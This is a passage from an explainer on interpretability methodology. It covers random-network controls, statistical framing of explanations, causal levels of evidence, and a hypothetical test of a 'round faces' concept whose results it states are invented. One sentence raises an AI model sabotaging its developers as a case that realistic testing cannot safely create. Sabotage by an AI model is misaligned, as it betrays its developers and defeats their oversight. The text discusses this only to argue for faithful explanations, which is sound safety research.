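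Wu and colleagues found that both papers had correctly described individual neurons but not how the neurons work together. In their account, each neuron's weights come from a small set of vectors that the reorderings only swap among themselves. A neuron's input weights fit this description if and only if they have both properties reported earlier. The account also explains why the networks learn one type of matrix much more often than another of the same size. Under this account, the common type needs at least 25 neurons, while the rare one needs 100.

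Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into proofs of the network's accuracy. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculated how far its score for the right answer exceeds the next best score. Then they calculated the most that the real network's scores could differ from these. Wherever the lead is larger than this maximum difference, the real network must also be right. A good explanation makes the proof shorter than checking all 14,400 pairs of inputs, because the idealised network treats every pair in the same way, so one run covers them all.

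A proof based on the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 trained networks. The calculation took about a third of the time needed to try every input. The proof guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and the researchers found that many of these deviated from the explanation. The proof based on Stander and colleagues' account guaranteed nothing for any network.

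A successful proof is strong evidence for an explanation, but a failed one isn't strong evidence against it, since the explanation may be partly right or the proof too pessimistic. The opposite was true of the several interventions that Stander and colleagues ran to support their account. Failing them could have refuted the account, but passing them was little evidence for it, because Wu and colleagues got similar results on a network that the account could not fit.

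Proofs of this kind need a mathematical definition of the right answer, which exists for reorderings but not for photographs of clocks. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers keep reviewing published claims and post failed replications and other small results. This remedy would apply more widely, and it would have helped readers who had seen only one of the first two papers.

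*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) asks researchers to look for rivals to their own claims before publishing. They would list every choice of analysis that a competent person could defend, run all the combinations, and report the share that lead to the most common conclusion:

π* = max_c n_c / N

Here n_c is the number of analyses that lead to conclusion c, and N is the total. If 17 of 20 analyses point to the same circuit, π* is 0.85, which meets a standard that allows up to 20% disagreement but not one that allows only 10%. A reader doesn't have to decide which analysis was right. However, researchers choose which analyses to include, and analyses that share a flaw can all agree. The evidence for the proposal so far also comes from only one model and one task.

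### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. A scan covers many small regions, so a few will appear to respond by chance unless researchers correct for the number of comparisons.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar results from AI. Researchers have used saliency maps, probes, SAEs and circuit searches to obtain plausible explanations from networks with random weights. In the paper's own demonstration, a probe on a version of the language model BERT with random weights could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. This is less strange than the salmon result, because a random network scrambles the words of a review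 but doesn't erase them, so a probe can still learn which scrambled patterns go with praise.

The researchers therefore compare each finding with the same analysis of random networks, much as others have done with partly frozen SAEs. If B random networks give scores T₁ to T_B and the trained network scores T, the p-value is:

p = (1 + number of random networks with a score of at least T) / (B + 1)

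An experiment on BERT compared the trained model with 20 random networks per test. Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed the test only in the middle layers.

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer can pass the usual threshold of 0.05 only by beating all of them. The test should also correct for multiple comparisons, as the salmon study showed. BERT has 12 layers, and the simplest correction for 12 comparisons would lower the threshold to about 0.004, which would require at least 239 random networks. On sentiment, the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, and more data might have confirmed it, so the result doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment.

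Passing the test shows that training made a difference, which Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues call a very low bar, but a label can still be wrong.

### Explanations as estimates

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a margin of error. A researcher would first specify three things: which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure a wrong answer. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error:

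L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, answer that e predicts)

D measures how far apart the two answers are. For the alarm clock network, a question might be "How much does the alarm clock score fall if someone covers the bells?" The permitted explanations might be lists of five weighted concepts, and D might be the difference between the predicted and actual fall in the score.

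The best explanation is the one with the smallest average error, and the problem is identifiable if only one explanation has that error. Unaltered catalogue photos, for example, can't distinguish an explanation that cites round faces from one that cites white backgrounds. A report based only on those photos should give both explanations and say that the evidence favours neither.

This also helps with the definitional objection. People can want different things from an explanation, but once they specify the questions, the best answer no longer depends on taste. The researchers call the framework tentative, and it doesn't settle the hardest choice, which is what questions to ask. Someone who picks easy questions will get a small error, so the questions need as much scrutiny as the result.

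### What observation and intervention can support

Joshi and colleagues sort questions about a model into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each level needs stronger evidence than the one before. Their example is a chat model that refuses harmful requests.

| Type of question | Example | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| observation | Do certain activations occur when the model refuses? | these activations predict refusal | this layer produces the refusal |
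| intervention | Does changing the activations change how often it refuses? | this change affects refusal on the tested prompts | this is the only mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
| counterfactual | For one prompt that the model answered, would a certain change have made it refuse? | the change would have worked for this prompt | it would work for other prompts |

Overlap, label scores and probe accuracy are all observations, so none of them can show that the model uses a concept.

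Interventions have limits as well. If removing a group of neurons stops a behaviour, the behaviour depended on them under those conditions, but other groups could produce it too. If removing them changes nothing, other neurons may be compensating. Adding a direction to the activations can make a model more polite without showing that the model normally uses that direction for politeness.

Researchers can run a network again on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas doctors can't treat the same patient both with and without a drug. This makes it easy to check a claim such as "With this activation at zero, the model would have refused." Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled data, which seems too pessimistic for these simplest cases. Claims that name a concept are harder to check. To test "If the model had recognised the danger,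 it would have refused," researchers also need to know which change to the activations amounts to recognising danger.

One study examined 185 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models to see how well their wording matched their evidence. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest more than the method supports. In a typical case, intervening on part of a model affects a behaviour, and the paper then calls that part "the circuit" for the behaviour. Such wording was more common in papers on circuits than in applied papers.

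The figure needs careful interpretation because language models labelled the claims and agreed with each other only moderately. The coding also treats "encodes" as a strong causal claim, although many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can recover the information. The figure falls to 47% when purely conventional phrases are excluded. The researchers warn against citing it as evidence that the findings are unreliable, but someone who reads only an abstract could easily conclude more than the experiment showed.

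### Is usefulness enough?

If true explanations are hard to establish, researchers could aim for useful ones instead. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for this approach in December 2025, after Google DeepMind's disappointing results with SAE probes. As Joshi and colleagues summarise the argument, researchers should choose practical tasks where success would bring them closer to their ultimate goal, and judge methods by the results. Researchers can tell little about what a model has learned from measures such as how well an SAE reconstructs activations, but a method that catches more harmful requests is clearly useful.

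*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) also discusses whether people can act on an explanation. One requirement is that they understand it, and the paper mentions benchmarks that check whether explanations match concepts experts already use, such as clinical scoring systems in medicine. For non-experts, it mentions measures of plausibility, or how reasonable an explanation looks, which don't test whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

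The main objection to the pragmatic view is that a tool can work for the wrong reasons. Lipton gives an example from earlier research, in which a model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The prediction was accurate because hospitals treated asthma patients more aggressively and fewer of them died, so the asthma rule would have passed tests on past records. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care urgently, asthma patients would have received less of the treatment that was saving them.

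Joshi and colleagues likewise argue that an interpretability tool's success on one task is evidence about another only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the first task and fail on the second. They count the poor results of SAE probes on shifted data as an example, because the training data did not determine which features would keep working after the shift.

A pragmatist can answer that tests should be more realistic. A hospital that wants a model for triage should test it on triage, and a company that fears new jailbreaks should test its detector on new jailbreaks. Sarkar adds, in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, that models can be useful even when both the model and the explanation are incorrect. The pragmatist's answer is good whenever people can run the realistic test, but it fails for situations that nobody can safely create in advance, such as a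 model actually sabotaging its developers. The truth of the explanation matters most in those situations.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that large models are complex systems, like brains or the weather, and that no account short enough for a person to grasp will capture how they work. They would rather study broad patterns in the activations than individual neurons and circuits. The work on reordering supports them to some extent, because it took three papers to explain about half of the networks trained on a task with 14,400 possible inputs.

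But their argument is about explaining a whole model. It doesn't rule out a true answer to a narrow question, such as whether a concept responds to round faces. Broad patterns need the same kind of experiment as narrow questions, because a direction in the activations that researchers label "honesty" could stand for formality or caution instead.

### Testing "this concept detects round faces"

Sinha and colleagues described concept #44 of their self-explaining network as capturing "rounded faces", based on pictures that strongly activated it. The following test of that claim is hypothetical, and its results are invented.

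If the claim is true, the concept will be active on objects with a round face and inactive on other objects. At least three other explanations fit catalogue photos of alarm clocks just as well: the concept might detect white backgrounds, circular objects of any kind, or old-fashioned household devices. The test therefore needs pictures for which all the explanations don't lead to the same prediction.

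| Picture | Round faces | White backgrounds | Circular objects | Old-fashioned devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| round alarm clock, catalogue photo | active | active | active | active |
| the same photo, edited to make the clock square | inactive | active | inactive | active |
| the round clock in a dark bedroom | active | inactive | active | active |
| dinner plate in a kitchen | inactive | inactive | active | inactive |
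| new smartwatch with a round face, on a wrist | active | inactive | active | inactive |

The first row is the kind of evidence that usually comes with a concept's name, and it doesn't distinguish between any of the four. The plate is the only picture that distinguishes round faces from circular objects. Without it, the test could not refute the rival that best fits the concept's leading examples, which were all circular.

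For a random control, the researchers could score the concept by the correlation between its activation and the presence of a round face, then repeat the analysis on 99 networks with random weights. If someone chose the concept by searching all 65 for the best fit to "round face", the control must repeat that search in each random network and use the best concept found. To reach a p-value of 0.01, the original concept must score higher than those from all 99 random networks.

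A second control would mix the trained network's concepts at random, as Bau and colleagues did with neurons. The mixtures contain the same information as the original concepts, so if they match round faces as well as concept #44 does, that concept is not special.

**Intervention on the picture.** Editing the same clocks to change only the face or only the background shows what the concept responds to. Before looking at any results, the researchers should write down what would refute the claim. They might decide to reject it if changing the background affects the activation at least half as much as changing the face. Suppose the average activations are:

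| | White background | Bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| round face | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| square face | 0.78 | 0.27 |

Making the clock's face square lowers the activation by 0.04, while moving the clock to a bedroom lowers it by 0.51. The claim is false, even though the concept was strongly active on the round clocks in the catalogue.

**Intervention on the concept.** Suppose the claim had passed, with activations of about 0.8 for round faces and 0.1 for square ones on both backgrounds. The concept would detect round faces, but the network might still not use it to recognise alarm clocks. To test this, the researchers could run the network on a round clock, replace the activation of concept #44 with its value for the square version of the same clock, and leave everything else unchanged. The replacement has to reach both routes to the prediction, because this network also has a selection network that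 bypasses the relevance scores.

Say the alarm clock score is 0.90 for the round clock and 0.60 for the square one. If the replacement lowers the round clock's score to 0.65, the concept accounts for most of the effect of a round face. If the score falls only to 0.88, "because of its round face" is a poor explanation of the prediction, at least as far as this concept is concerned. But the network might have a second concept that also detects round faces and makes up for the loss of the first. Before concluding that the network ignores round faces, the researchers should find every concept that responds to the edited faces and replace them all at once.
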